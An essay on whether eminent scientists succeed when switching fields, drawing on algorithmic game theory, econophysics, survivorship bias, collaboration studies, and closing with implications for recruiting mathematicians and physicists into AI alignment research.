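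Computer scientists did contribute to a related problem. Advertisers have limited budgets, and a search company has to choose which advertisements to show without knowing what people will search for later. In 2005 Aranyak Mehta, Amin Saberi, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani found a method that also has a worst-case guarantee. It earns at least 63 percent of what the company could have earned with perfect foresight, if each bid is small compared with the advertiser's budget.

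The American auction of television frequencies in 2016 and 2017 needed both economics and computer science. The government bought frequencies from broadcasters and sold them to buyers such as mobile phone companies for about $19.8 billion. It had to move the remaining stations into fewer channels without causing interference, and checking whether a given set of stations would fit can be extremely hard. The economist Paul Milgrom led the design team, and the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown led work on software that completed nearly all of these checks within a minute each. Leyton-Brown had studied auctions since his doctorate, so he did not switch fields after establishing himself in another.

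The founders mainly built a field on the border between economics and computer science, where computer scientists usually judged the work. They made real contributions to game theory, but they did not have to compete for jobs in economics departments or persuade most economists to change how they worked. They also kept their posts, students and usual journals, so they would have lost little if the work had failed. A computer scientist who gave up her post to study unemployment would risk much more.

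### Physicists who studied markets

Eugene Stanley, a physicist at Boston University, was in his mid-fifties when he helped found econophysics in the mid-1990s. He had become known for studying how materials change state, as when a magnet loses its magnetism at a certain temperature. Near such a change, very different materials follow the same mathematical laws. Stanley and other physicists hoped to find similar regularities in the large fluctuations of markets.

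Physicists had some success with share prices. A traditional model assumes that price changes follow a bell curve, on which very large changes almost never happen. Stanley's group found that in several stock markets the chance of a change larger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*³. By this rule, a change of more than ten standard deviations is only eight times rarer than one of more than five. A bell curve makes it over 10¹⁶ times rarer, and so greatly underestimates the risk of a crash.

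Other models borrowed more directly from physics. In 2000, Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko modeled an economy in which people meet at random and hand money to one another, much as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide. The total amount of money is fixed, and nobody can go into debt. Whatever people start with, the share who have more than an amount *m* settles at e^(−*m*/*T*), where *T* is the average amount per person. If the average is $100, about 14 percent of people have over $200 and 39 percent have under $50, even though everyone follows the same rules.

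Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006), in *Worrying trends in econophysics*, credited physicists with important findings, mainly about finance and industry, where data are plentiful. But the four economists made these objections:

- Econophysicists often didn't know what economists had already done. Herbert Simon had anticipated many of their findings in 1955, and Benoit Mandelbrot had in 1963.
- They resisted rigorous statistical methods. Data from another common distribution, the lognormal, can easily look as though they follow a rule such as 1/*x*³.
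- They expected to find universal laws in many areas of economic life.
- Their theories often treated money like energy, which is neither created nor destroyed when molecules collide.

The physicist Joseph McCauley acknowledged in his reply, *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, that the four critics were not defending orthodox economics. Two of them had written critiques of the standard theory that he considered very useful, and had endorsed his book.

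McCauley accepted two of the objections. He agreed that physicists had no good reason to expect universal laws, since the power in rules like 1/*x*³ ranges from about 2 to 7 in different markets. He also called the conservation of money "a silly assumption", because banks create money when they lend, though he said most leading groups didn't assume it. He denied that Simon and Mandelbrot had anticipated the field's main results, and gave more credit to M. F. M. Osborne, who had published a model of share prices in 1958.

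On statistics, McCauley argued that economists start with a model and force the data to fit it, while his group starts with the data. This is a fair warning, but careful tests are still needed because, as he pointed out himself, many different models can fit the same limited data.

His answer on the existing literature was the weakest. He thought physicists should study earlier economics "mainly to avoid making the same mistakes", and suggested that economics students drop courses on markets and the wider economy to make time for physics, programming and cell biology. Even if the standard theory is wrong, economists have learned a great deal about how particular industries work and which data are unreliable. A newcomer who ignores this knowledge will probably repeat some of their mistakes.

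McCauley cited employers' hiring as evidence that physicists had useful skills. When he spoke to about thirty modellers at the energy company Enron in 2000, nearly all were physicists or engineers, and none were economists. Banks had been hiring physicists since the 1980s. This hiring shows demand for mathematics and programming, but a trading firm can profit from those skills without a better theory of the economy.

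Econophysics did not win over economists in the following decade. In *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, Ormerod (2016) said that the field still lacked influence with economists and policymakers, and that poor knowledge of economics and weak statistics remained obstacles. He was one of the original four critics, so his assessment isn't independent. But publication records also suggest that the field stayed close to physics. *Growth and dynamics of Econophysics* (2020) found that its papers cited physics most and economics second, and counted 739 papers in one physics journal, *Physica A*.

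### Why the two groups fared differently

The computer scientists made more use of existing economics than the physicists did. They began with Nash equilibrium, mechanism design and Pigou's example of congested roads, and added questions that economists had seldom asked. Many econophysicists wanted to replace the standard theory. *The Institutionalization of Econophysics in the Shadow of Physics* (2012) describes their field as resting on different fundamental assumptions from mainstream economics. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of econophysicists not knowing the economics literature from the effect of their rejecting it. Economists may have welcomed the computer scientists partly because the newcomers' results left most of economics in place.

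Economist co-authors don't explain the difference. The computer scientists had none on their four founding papers, while some physicists worked with economists. Per Bak and Simon Nørrelykke developed a model of money with the economist Martin Shubik, but McCauley considered the model a failure. Stanley's group worked with the economist Xavier Gabaix, and in 2006 they published a theory of large market movements in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal. Gabaix may have helped the group reach that audience.

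The fit between method and problem is the best-supported explanation, although the two groups also had different aims. Computer scientists are good at proving what must be true of a precisely defined system, such as a game. Anyone can check such a proof without deciding whether real people behave as the game assumes. Econophysicists made claims about actual markets, which are much harder to settle. Their critics and McCauley agreed that physicists had done their best work in finance, where they had millions of prices to study. McCauley's group had avoided the rest of economics because the data were too sparse for them to choose between competing models.

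## How far the famous successes can be trusted as evidence

Histories of molecular biology and algorithmic game theory mostly cover people whose moves worked. They are unlikely to mention a physicist who spent five years on biology, found nothing and went back to physics. Using these histories to assess how well switching fields works risks *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a practice by its successes because its failures left no record.

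*Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences* (Dietrich, 2006) introduces a collection of essays about people who came to biology from elsewhere. Dietrich and his co-editor, Oren Harman, wanted to know how such moves lead to new ideas, so they chose outsiders who had innovated. Even the outsiders they regret having no room for, including Delbrück and Benzer, are famous. The collection can therefore help explain how outsiders succeed, but not how often they do.

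The Works in Progress essay on amateurs argues that many of the biggest scientific leaps began with outsiders. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what share of outsiders made a leap, which is what someone thinking of switching needs to know. For example, if outsiders made 30 of a field's 100 great discoveries but were half the people working in it, they did much worse than insiders.

### How many people tried

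A list of famous successes doesn't show how often eminent scientists succeed after switching fields, because it doesn't include everyone who switched. Suppose we can name 20 who did celebrated work afterwards. That is half of those who switched if there were 40 of them, but only one in 20 if there were 400.

Either rate also needs to be compared with the rate for similar scientists who stayed in their home fields, some of whom will have done further celebrated work there. The table gives two possible rates for this group. All the figures are invented.

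| Eminent scientists who switched | Share who succeeded | If 2% of similar stayers succeeded | If 15% of similar stayers succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | Switchers did 25 times as well | Switchers did over 3 times as well |
| 400 | 5% | Switchers did 2.5 times as well | Switchers did a third as well |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, because nobody has a full list of eminent scientists who switched fields. The success rate of scientists who stayed in their field is also easy to underestimate. A physicist who solves a problem in biology makes a better story than one who solves another problem in physics, so people may remember only the first.

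### Regression to the mean

Ignoring the famous cases and comparing eminent switchers with their own past can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to blame the switch for a decline that was likely anyway. Exceptional records usually owe something to luck, such as a problem that was ready to be solved or an unusually good student. That luck seldom lasts, so later results tend to regress to the mean whether or not the scientist changes fields.

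Suppose we score every scientist's work in two successive decades, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The correlation between the two scores is 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position, and 0 that the first score gave no information about the second.) The expected later score is then:

later score = correlation × earlier score

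Scientists who scored 3 in the first decade will average 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in the second, even though none of them has changed field. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 4 percent of them will match or beat their earlier score, but about 96 percent will still score above average.

Suppose a group of scientists who scored 3 switches fields and averages 1.2 in the new one. Their score has fallen by 1.8, but similar scientists who stayed fell by 1.5, so at most 0.3 of the fall is due to the move. Comparing the switchers with the average insider instead could make the same move look like a great success, because they are 1.2 ahead.

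The expected fall depends on how we measured the earlier work. A record of 100 good papers probably contains less luck than a single great discovery. If the correlation between earlier and later scores were 0.8, scientists who first scored 3 standard deviations above the mean would later average 2.4. A scientist famous for one result should therefore fall further, on average, than one with an equally high score for steady work, whether or not either changes fields.

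### Why people leave, and when

Some eminent scientists switch fields because their old work has stopped producing results, so comparing them with similar scientists who stayed can make switching look worse than it was. Suppose 8 percent of the stayers' papers are hits, but a particular chemist has run out of ideas and would manage only 3 percent if she stayed. She moves to biology and manages 5 percent. Her hit rate is 3 percentage points below the stayers', but 2 points above what it would have been had she stayed.

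Some scientists switch fields only once they have a good opening, such as an unsolved problem suited to their methods and a colleague who knows the subject. If a physicist switches with such an opening and 12 percent of her papers become hits, against a baseline of 8 percent, switching appears to add 4 percentage points. An equally able physicist who switched without an opening might manage only 4 percent, a loss of 4 points.

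Researchers can partly correct for declining output before a switch by comparing switchers with stayers whose output had been falling in the same way. It is harder to correct for a promising opportunity in the new field, because databases don't record unpublished ideas or conversations. The famous switchers probably include unusually many people who had such opportunities. Some scientists whose old work had stopped yielding much may have switched sensibly without becoming famous, because their results were decent rather than great.

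### Attempts to count everyone

In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh tried to avoid relying on famous cases. They studied X-ray astronomy, which began in earnest in the 1960s and had many physicists among its pioneers. They compared the field's innovators with its other researchers to test an old idea in sociology, that people on the margins of a field are more likely to innovate. They did not find convincing support for it.

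In a two-page reply, *Is the marginality effect all that marginal?* (1984), Simonton argued that Gieryn and Hirsh had dismissed the effect too quickly. Handberg commented on their study in the same issue, in *Response To Gieryn And Hirsh* (1984), and Gieryn and Hirsh answered both.

The results from a single specialty can easily be too uncertain to settle whether outsiders innovate more, so a reader could reasonably see either no reliable effect or a promising one. If 13 of 100 outsiders and 17 of 200 insiders were innovators, the rates would be 13 percent and 8.5 percent, making outsiders about one and a half times as likely to innovate. But even if being an outsider made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

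The dispute also has limited bearing on eminent scientists who switch fields. Most of the people who developed X-ray astronomy in its early years had recently earned their doctorates, and older astronomers were less likely to take it up. A newcomer of 28 and a celebrated physicist of 55 might both count as marginal, but they differ in what they have to lose and how much time they have to learn.

Simonton later studied differences in eminence among 314 famous people. According to his *Select Publication Abstracts*, the most illustrious had backgrounds that were neither typical nor marginal, though very slightly closer to typical. This is evidence against the idea that great achievers are oddities. But everyone in the sample was famous, so the study compares degrees of success and includes no failures.

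More recent studies use databases to cover whole fields. *Emergence of breakthroughs* (Chai and Fleming, 2011) points out that histories of discoveries usually cover only the winners, their close colleagues and their main rivals. Chai and Fleming studied RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA silences particular genes. In 1990 plant biologists added a pigment gene to petunias to make the flowers a darker purple, and some came out white. Researchers working on fungi soon saw a similar effect. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello found the cause in worms in 1998, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2006.

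Chai and Fleming set out to predict who in the whole research community would make the discovery, using only information from before it happened. They asked whether career stage, specialisation or a place at the edge of the community made a difference. This tests a theory about outsiders much better than looking for something unusual in the winners' biographies afterwards, although its weakness is that one breakthrough has very few winners.

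*Innovations are disproportionately likely in the periphery* covers every paper in evolutionary medicine, more than 6,000 in all. It counts an idea as an innovation if it was new and other researchers kept using it. Innovations were more common at the edges of the field. But someone who has worked in a field for decades can also write a paper far from its usual subjects, so this doesn't show that scientists who switch fields do well.

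The InnoCentive contests are useful for the same reason, since Jeppesen and Lakhani had data on over 12,000 scientists, most of whom won nothing.

### People who vanish from the data

Even a study that starts with everyone can later lose the people who failed. In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia concede that the gains they found among physicists who changed direction are "inevitably affected by the survival bias". A physicist who changed direction and then stopped publishing has no later papers to include in the average.

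*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows researchers who published at two leading machine learning conferences before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, transformed their field. After 2013, those who had stuck most closely to their research topics lost impact relative to the others. But some researchers stopped publishing at the conferences, and if many of them had changed topic and failed, changing topic would look better than it was.

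The researchers who left tended to be earlier in their careers and to have had slightly less impact before 2013. Their weak records seem to explain their departure better than their willingness to change topic does, so the penalty for persistence is probably not just a result of who left. However, the penalty disappeared when the study assigned an impact of zero to everyone who had left. That assumption is extreme, because researchers can leave two conferences and still publish elsewhere, and citation data from outside the conferences suggest that these people still had some impact. Still, the main result depends on what happened to them, and finding out would require tracing them.

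### Nobel laureates who went wrong

Sceptics can cite famous cases too. Some Nobel laureates have made such poor claims outside their own subjects that people joke about "Nobel disease".

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954. In 1970, at 69, he published a book that recommended large daily doses of vitamin C to prevent colds. Later trials found that regular doses make colds slightly shorter but don't stop most people from catching them. In 1976 he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital who didn't take it.

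Cameron and Pauling picked the comparison patients from hospital records, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The Mayo Clinic ran trials that randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo, and found no benefit in 1979 or 1985. Pauling made much the same mistake as someone who compares scientists who switch fields with those who stay, without asking how each group came about.

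William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor. From the 1960s he claimed that Black Americans were genetically less intelligent than white Americans, and proposed paying people with low test scores to be sterilised. He had no training in genetics or psychology, and his argument had a basic flaw. Even if genes explain much of the variation in scores within each group, different circumstances can account for the whole gap between the groups. If a farmer sows the same mixture of seeds in rich soil and in poor soil, genes will explain much of the variation in plant height within each field, but the difference between the fields will be due to the soil.

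These cases are as biased towards failure as the histories of molecular biology are towards success. We remember them because a brilliant scientist saying something foolish makes a good story. Walter Brattain, who shared the Nobel Prize with Shockley, later studied models of the surface of living cells while teaching at a small college. Few people cite this work as an example of either success or failure.

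More than 600 people have won a science Nobel. If 20 of them had made notorious claims outside their fields, that would be about 3 percent. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many other laureates had taken up new subjects without embarrassing themselves, and how often scientists of the same age without a prize make similar claims and get no attention.

Pauling also belongs on the list of successes. In 1949, when he was already one of the world's leading chemists, he and his colleagues showed that sickle-cell anaemia comes from an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Two years later he and two others described the alpha helix, a basic structure in proteins. This work relied on his knowledge of molecules, whereas judging a cancer treatment requires skill in running clinical trials. His record fits the view that results depend on how well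 a scientist's methods suit the problem, though he was also some 25 years older when he turned to cancer. Shockley is a poorer example of a switcher, because he campaigned in public and never learned the field he made claims about.

### A study that would settle more

A study that avoided these problems would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers list eminent scientists at the time they decide to switch, using applications for retraining grants, requests for leave and new appointments. A list based on papers in the new field would leave out everyone who never managed to publish one.
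2. They match each switcher with several people of the same age, field and past record who stay. They also record how well the switcher's method suits the new field, before anyone knows the result.
3. They follow everyone for ten years, including people who return to their old field or give up research.
4. Specialists who don't know which scientists had switched judge the best work that each person produced.

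Matching switchers with stayers would have to go beyond counting papers and citations. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) matched prizewinners with scientists who had equal output and impact up to the year of the prize. Yet the prizewinners' papers had become more innovative than their peers' about five years before the prize, and the gap grew every year until then. Switchers may likewise differ from stayers in ways that counts don't capture. Choosing the contenders for the Fields Medal studies raised a similar problem.

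Researchers can also estimate from each person's record how likely she was to switch, and give more weight to stayers who looked likely to. Yang and colleagues weighted stayers when they compared physicists who changed their habits with those who didn't. In one common version, a stayer with a 50 percent chance of switching counts four times as much as one with a 20 percent chance. Weighting still can't account for anything missing from the record, such as a good opening.

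The study would need to be large. If 20 percent of stayers and 10 percent of switchers produce a major result within ten years, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single university is likely to have that many eminent switchers, so many institutions or a large funder would have to take part.

A funder could deal with the problem of openings by holding a lottery. It would invite eminent scientists to apply for money to change fields, reject the weak applications and choose among the rest at random. The winners and losers would then have similar ideas and similar reasons for wanting to leave, on average. The losers should get the same amount of money for work in their home fields, since otherwise the study would partly measure the effect of the money.

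Some losers would switch anyway, and some winners would decide not to. Suppose 70 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers switch, and the winners' hit rate over the next ten years is 1 percentage point lower than the losers'. The lottery caused an extra 50 percent of winners to switch, so the estimated effect of switching on those people is −1/0.5, or a loss of 2 percentage points.

A lottery would take more than a decade to produce an answer, but researchers could run a rougher study with old records. They could start with everyone who belonged to a national academy of sciences in 1995, identify the switchers using only papers published by 2000, and compare the switchers' work over the next ten years with that of similar members who stayed in their fields. This would miss people who tried a new field but never published in it, unless the researchers also searched grant applications and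 letters or interviewed surviving members.

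## Working with specialists from the new field

Max Delbrück worked with Salvador Luria in biology, and chemists corrected Watson and Crick. A good partner could supply a newcomer's missing facts within months. Missing judgement is harder to make up for, because a newcomer who lacks it may not realise that she needs to ask.

### What an insider supplies

A specialist can tell a newcomer which problems in the field have already been solved. In 1994 the obesity researcher Mary Tai published a method for finding the area under a curve of blood sugar readings by dividing it into strips and adding up their areas. Mathematicians had used this method, the trapezoid rule, for centuries, and any of them could have told her so. Tai wasn't changing fields, but a scientist who does runs the same risk of rediscovering a known result.

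Insiders also have some sense of which published results to distrust. Anna Dreber and colleagues had psychologists bet on whether 41 results would hold up when the 2015 psychology replication project retested them, and the bets were right 71 percent of the time. In a 2020 study of 27 other experiments, people with no background in social science guessed right 59 percent of the time from a short description, and 67 percent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The two sets of experiments may not have been equally hard to judge, but a careful newcomer can probably spot some weak results herself.

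Some techniques are very hard to learn from papers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No team managed it from written instructions alone, and every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. One detail missing from the early papers was that certain wires had to be short. Builders who had copied a working laser often had short wires without knowing that the length mattered, so they couldn't have told a newcomer about it.

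A partner can also catch mistakes early. When Watson and Crick showed Rosalind Franklin their first model of DNA in 1951, she quickly pointed out that it contained far too little water. A newcomer working alone might have spent months building on such a model.

A partner from the new field has to know the right part of it. Linus Pauling studied vitamin C with a surgeon, but he needed a specialist in clinical trials.

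### Enough fluency to talk to specialists

A newcomer can't use a specialist's advice without understanding it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Robert Evans (2002) distinguished *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work fluently with specialists without being able to do it. A biologist with interactional expertise in topology could follow an argument about whether a theorem applies to her data, and ask a sensible question about it, without being able to prove the theorem.

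Collins tested the idea on himself in 2006. He had spent more than thirty years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He and one of the physicists each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine other specialists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The test shows that he could talk like a physicist, but the questions required no calculation, so it doesn't show whether he could do physics.

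This kind of fluency is about the minimum a switcher needs to work with insiders. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments on the tumour problem, most students could use a solution from another subject once somebody hinted that it was relevant. A biologist can give a mathematician that sort of hint only if one of them can describe the problem in terms the other recognises. If the mathematics is easier to explain than the biology, it may save time for the biologist to learn to talk about mathematics.

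Thirty years is far too long for a senior scientist changing fields to wait, but Collins wasn't a physicist and had other work, so a scientist who switches may need less time. Collins and Evans think people acquire this fluency mainly by spending time with specialists, so a newcomer who only reads about the field may still misunderstand the specialists.

### Whether collaborators reduce the loss

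Hill and colleagues looked at whether teamwork protects scientists from the pivot penalty. They compared small teams with large ones, and teams of previous collaborators with teams that included new collaborators. The penalty persisted in all these groups, both for papers on COVID-19 and for other papers.

This may be less discouraging than it seems for scientists who hope that a partner will solve the problem, because a new co-author is not necessarily a specialist in the new field. A scientist who models crime might write about COVID-19 with another crime modeller she has never worked with before. An old co-author may also be a specialist in the new field, if the two once worked together on something else.

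The comparison also uses the average pivot size of a paper's authors, and bringing in an insider lowers that average. The pivot sizes below are invented.

| Team | Pivot size of each author | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two crime modellers, working together for the first time | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A crime modeller and a virologist | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Five crime modellers and a virologist | 0.95 (five times), 0.15 | 0.82 |

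Two authors can't have an average pivot close to 1 if one of them is an insider, so the two-author papers with the largest pivots come from pairs who are both new to the subject. If the virologist improves the paper, her help will appear in the data as better results for papers with medium pivots, and the penalty will look just as steep. The results are good evidence that adding people doesn't remove the penalty, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adding a specialist from the new field.

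Other research also suggests that the number of people matters less than who they are and how they work together. The blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint by Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou, who studied more than 14 million papers. They argue that a collaboration's structure has more to do with how disruptive its work is than its number of authors does. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when the post appeared.

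Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, studied inventors who entered fields that were new to them. They reasoned that unfamiliar knowledge might make an inventor's work more novel, but that her lack of expertise might make it less valuable. They found both effects, and the loss of value appears to have been smaller for inventors who worked with people experienced in the new field. However, these specialists can choose their partners and may agree to work only with newcomers who have promising ideas, in which case some of these inventions would have done well anyway.

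Insiders also seem to influence whether scientists take up a subject. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, studied 20 topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. For each topic, they identified scientists who had never published on it but had co-written a paper on something else with someone who had. They then checked which of them published on the topic in the following years.

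Scientists with even one such contact were much more likely to start on the topic than those with none, and further contacts raised the chance again. Venturini and colleagues compared this with what would happen if each contact had a separate, equal chance of drawing the scientist in. If that chance is *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* contacts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If contacts acted independently and *p* were 5 percent, four contacts would give a probability of about 19 percent. For most topics, the observed probabilities were higher than a baseline calculated this way, so contacts seem to reinforce one another. The probabilities for fluid dynamics and statistical physics were lower, perhaps because these topics are so broad that a scientist's contacts there work on very different things.

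Contacts who published more had more influence on their co-authors, who were also more likely to write their first paper on the topic with them. But prominent scientists who usually worked with many co-authors had less influence on each one. Venturini and colleagues suggest that these scientists had less time for each person. This fits the idea that a newcomer learns more from an attentive specialist than from a famous one with a large group.

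People who already share an interest may also be more likely to work together, so the contacts may not have caused the moves. Starting on a topic is also different from doing well in it. Venturini and colleagues identified who knew the topic but didn't measure how good the newcomers' work was. Hill and colleagues measured impact but didn't separate insiders from other co-authors in their team comparisons. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that a recommender from the target discipline greatly reduces the disadvantage of doctoral applicants from other fields, but this result also concerns entry rather than later performance.

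Senior scientists often have to find new collaborators when they change topic. In *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied the same 3,420 physicists as the 2018 study of topic switching. About 11 percent of a physicist's existing collaborators joined the next new topic, as did 25 percent of those who had published with the physicist in the previous two years. Both percentages fell as careers went on. This may be because older physicists had a separate group of specialists for each subject, who would have been less useful on other subjects.

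A better test would use each author's own pivot size and check which co-authors had already published in the target field. Researchers could then compare the papers a switcher wrote with such an insider to those she wrote without one. This comparison could still mislead if insiders join only the better projects. Cases in which an insider died or fell ill during a partnership would help address this problem, because the newcomer would lose her collaborator for reasons unrelated to the quality of her ideas.

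### Forms of partnership

Delbrück and Luria worked as equals, and each supplied something the other lacked. Some evidence supports this arrangement. *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (2026) describes an earlier study that sorted team members into leaders and supporters and found that flatter teams produced more novel work. But novel work can still be wrong, and a mathematician and a biologist working as equals can't check each other's proofs and experiments, so each may trust the other's half too much. They may also disagree about what is worth publishing, because a theorem that delights a mathematician may be of no use to biologists.

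Universities may find it easier to have an eminent newcomer supervise a junior specialist, since she can bring money and he needs a job. He can run the experiments while she learns the field. But he may be reluctant to tell her that an idea is bad, because she writes his references and decides whether to renew his contract. He is also less likely than an older specialist to know why researchers abandoned a problem twenty years ago.

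*Nobel and novice* (2022) suggests how strong deference to eminent scientists can be. Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger colleague. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| The little-known author | 65% |
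| No name | 48% |
| The Nobel laureate | 23% |

Smith was an expert on the subject, so some of this trust was reasonable. Reviewers might trust a laureate from another field less. But these reviewers had nothing to fear from Smith, whereas a junior partner's career depends on the senior colleague. An eminent newcomer could protect herself by showing her plans to a second insider who doesn't work for her, and by asking him why the project might fail before asking his opinion of it.

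A junior specialist who works with a senior newcomer also takes risks. If the project fails, he has lost years he needed to establish himself, while she still has her reputation. If it succeeds, readers may give her most of the credit. The best young specialists may therefore refuse to collaborate, and a newcomer might end up with a partner who had few other offers.

She could instead join an established insider's group, where colleagues could correct her every day and she wouldn't have to run a laboratory she doesn't understand. She would have to accept a junior role for a while, which many famous scientists might find hard. She could also pick up the group's assumptions along with its skills, and so lose the fresh view that made her worth recruiting. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* reports that researchers in established teams were slower to adapt when deep learning transformed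 machine learning. A newcomer who joined one of those teams just before the change might have spent her first years learning methods that were about to lose much of their value.

Short courses take less of the specialists' time, because one specialist can teach many people at once. The phage course taught physicists practical skills with bacteria and viruses, and introduced them to people they could ask for help later. It prepared Leo Szilard well enough to start a laboratory without an experienced biologist. But phage was unusually easy to teach, because the experiments were quick and cheap and researchers had agreed to use the same few viruses. In a field whose specialists still disagree about methods, newcomers might learn one teacher's opinions. They also make most of their mistakes after the course ends, so they still need someone to ask for help.

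### The cost of the insider's time

A specialist who helps a newcomer has less time for her own research. As a hypothetical example, suppose that every paper is worth the same and that a biologist working alone publishes two good papers a year. A mathematician joins her, and for the first two years teaching him takes 40 percent of her time and produces no joint papers. From the third year, their joint work takes 30 percent of her time.

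She publishes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 papers of her own in each of the first two years, and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in each later year. The last column shows how many joint papers the pair must publish each year from the third onwards to match what she would have done alone.

| Length of the partnership | Her papers if she works alone | Her own papers if she takes a partner | Joint papers needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
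| 3 years | 6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 10 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 20 | 13.6 | 0.8 |

Over ten years, the pair does better than the biologist alone if it publishes more than 0.8 joint papers a year, a modest rate for two able researchers. If the mathematician gives up after three years, the pair does better only if its single year of joint work produces more papers than the biologist used to publish in a year of full-time research. A newcomer who leaves early can therefore leave the specialist with fewer papers than she would have published alone, even if the newcomer was learning well.

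The mathematician also gives up time he could have spent on mathematics. If he would have published one good paper a year there, the pair needs to publish about two joint papers a year over the decade to match what they would have done separately.

The biologist might have spent those hours on a doctoral student instead, who would cost less to employ and could have forty years of research ahead. The mathematician is the better choice only if he brings something the student couldn't easily learn, such as a method biologists don't have. He can free some of the biologist's time by paying an assistant to do some of her routine work.

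The demands on specialists' time matter most in a small field. If 20 newcomers each took up 40 percent of a specialist's time, they would use the equivalent of eight full-time specialists. A field with 500 specialists could probably sustain that for two years, but one with 30 would lose more than a quarter of its research time.

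## What the evidence implies for recruiting mathematicians and physicists into AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and several organisations now want to recruit mathematicians and physicists for it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, announced that he would leave the University of Toronto for the AI company OpenAI. In September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. They are starting with $10 million and hiring dozens of theorists. Resolution, another new non-profit that concentrates on theory, has a grant of up to $160 million, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

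### Theory and experiments

Some alignment researchers run experiments on trained models. In *activation steering*, for example, they record the numbers inside a model while it reads polite text and rude text, and calculate the average difference between the two sets. They then add that difference to the numbers inside the model while it writes, to make it more polite. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls the technique often brittle and unreliable. But an experiment on a small model may take only hours, so a newcomer can soon learn whether an idea works on that model.

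Theorists want to know whether a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. Resolution, for example, hopes to prove that a training method, given enough time and data, makes unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely. Such proofs would rest on assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested combining proofs with scientific models of the world.

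Levine explains one theorem that gives a sense of this work. Two programs play a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Each can read the other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

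1. Let *S* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of *S* exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove this whole step.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if arithmetic can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
4. So a proof of *S* exists, and both programs find it.

A logician who has never trained a model could study how long such proofs need to be. However, today's AI systems don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so the theorem doesn't show how to make them cooperate.

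Much of the field needs skills other than mathematics and physics. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists monitoring AI systems and making society more resilient to them among its research priorities.

### How alignment compares with earlier target fields

The table compares alignment with three fields that switchers entered successfully. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Phage genetics, about 1940 | Radio astronomy, 1946 | Algorithmic game theory, 1999 | AI alignment, 2026 |
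|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | Few people had used phage to study genes | 13 years after the first discovery | New questions in an established subject | About 25 years old, but small until the late 2010s |
| Literature to learn | Short | Short | A few ideas from economics | Short, but experiments also require machine learning |
| Fit of the newcomers' methods | Good for statistics | Excellent for radar skills | Excellent for proofs | Good for precisely stated problems, doubtful for others |
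| Feedback | About a day | Days or weeks | Anyone could check a proof | Fast on current models, unavailable for future ones |
| Insiders | Very few | Very few | Many economists | Many recent recruits, few experienced researchers |

Alignment is young enough that a mathematician could probably read its main theoretical papers in a few months. Experimental work is harder to enter because machine learning has a large literature and changes quickly. Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists gained more than generalists when their area of mathematics began to advance faster, which suggests that a newcomer would struggle to keep up.

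Alignment differs from the other fields most in how soon researchers can learn whether they are right. In his phage experiments, Delbrück could count spots on a dish the next day. Nobody can test how an AI system far more capable than people will behave until someone builds it, and experiments on current models may not settle the question. Slow feedback was also one of Delbrück's difficulties when he moved from phage to a fungus.

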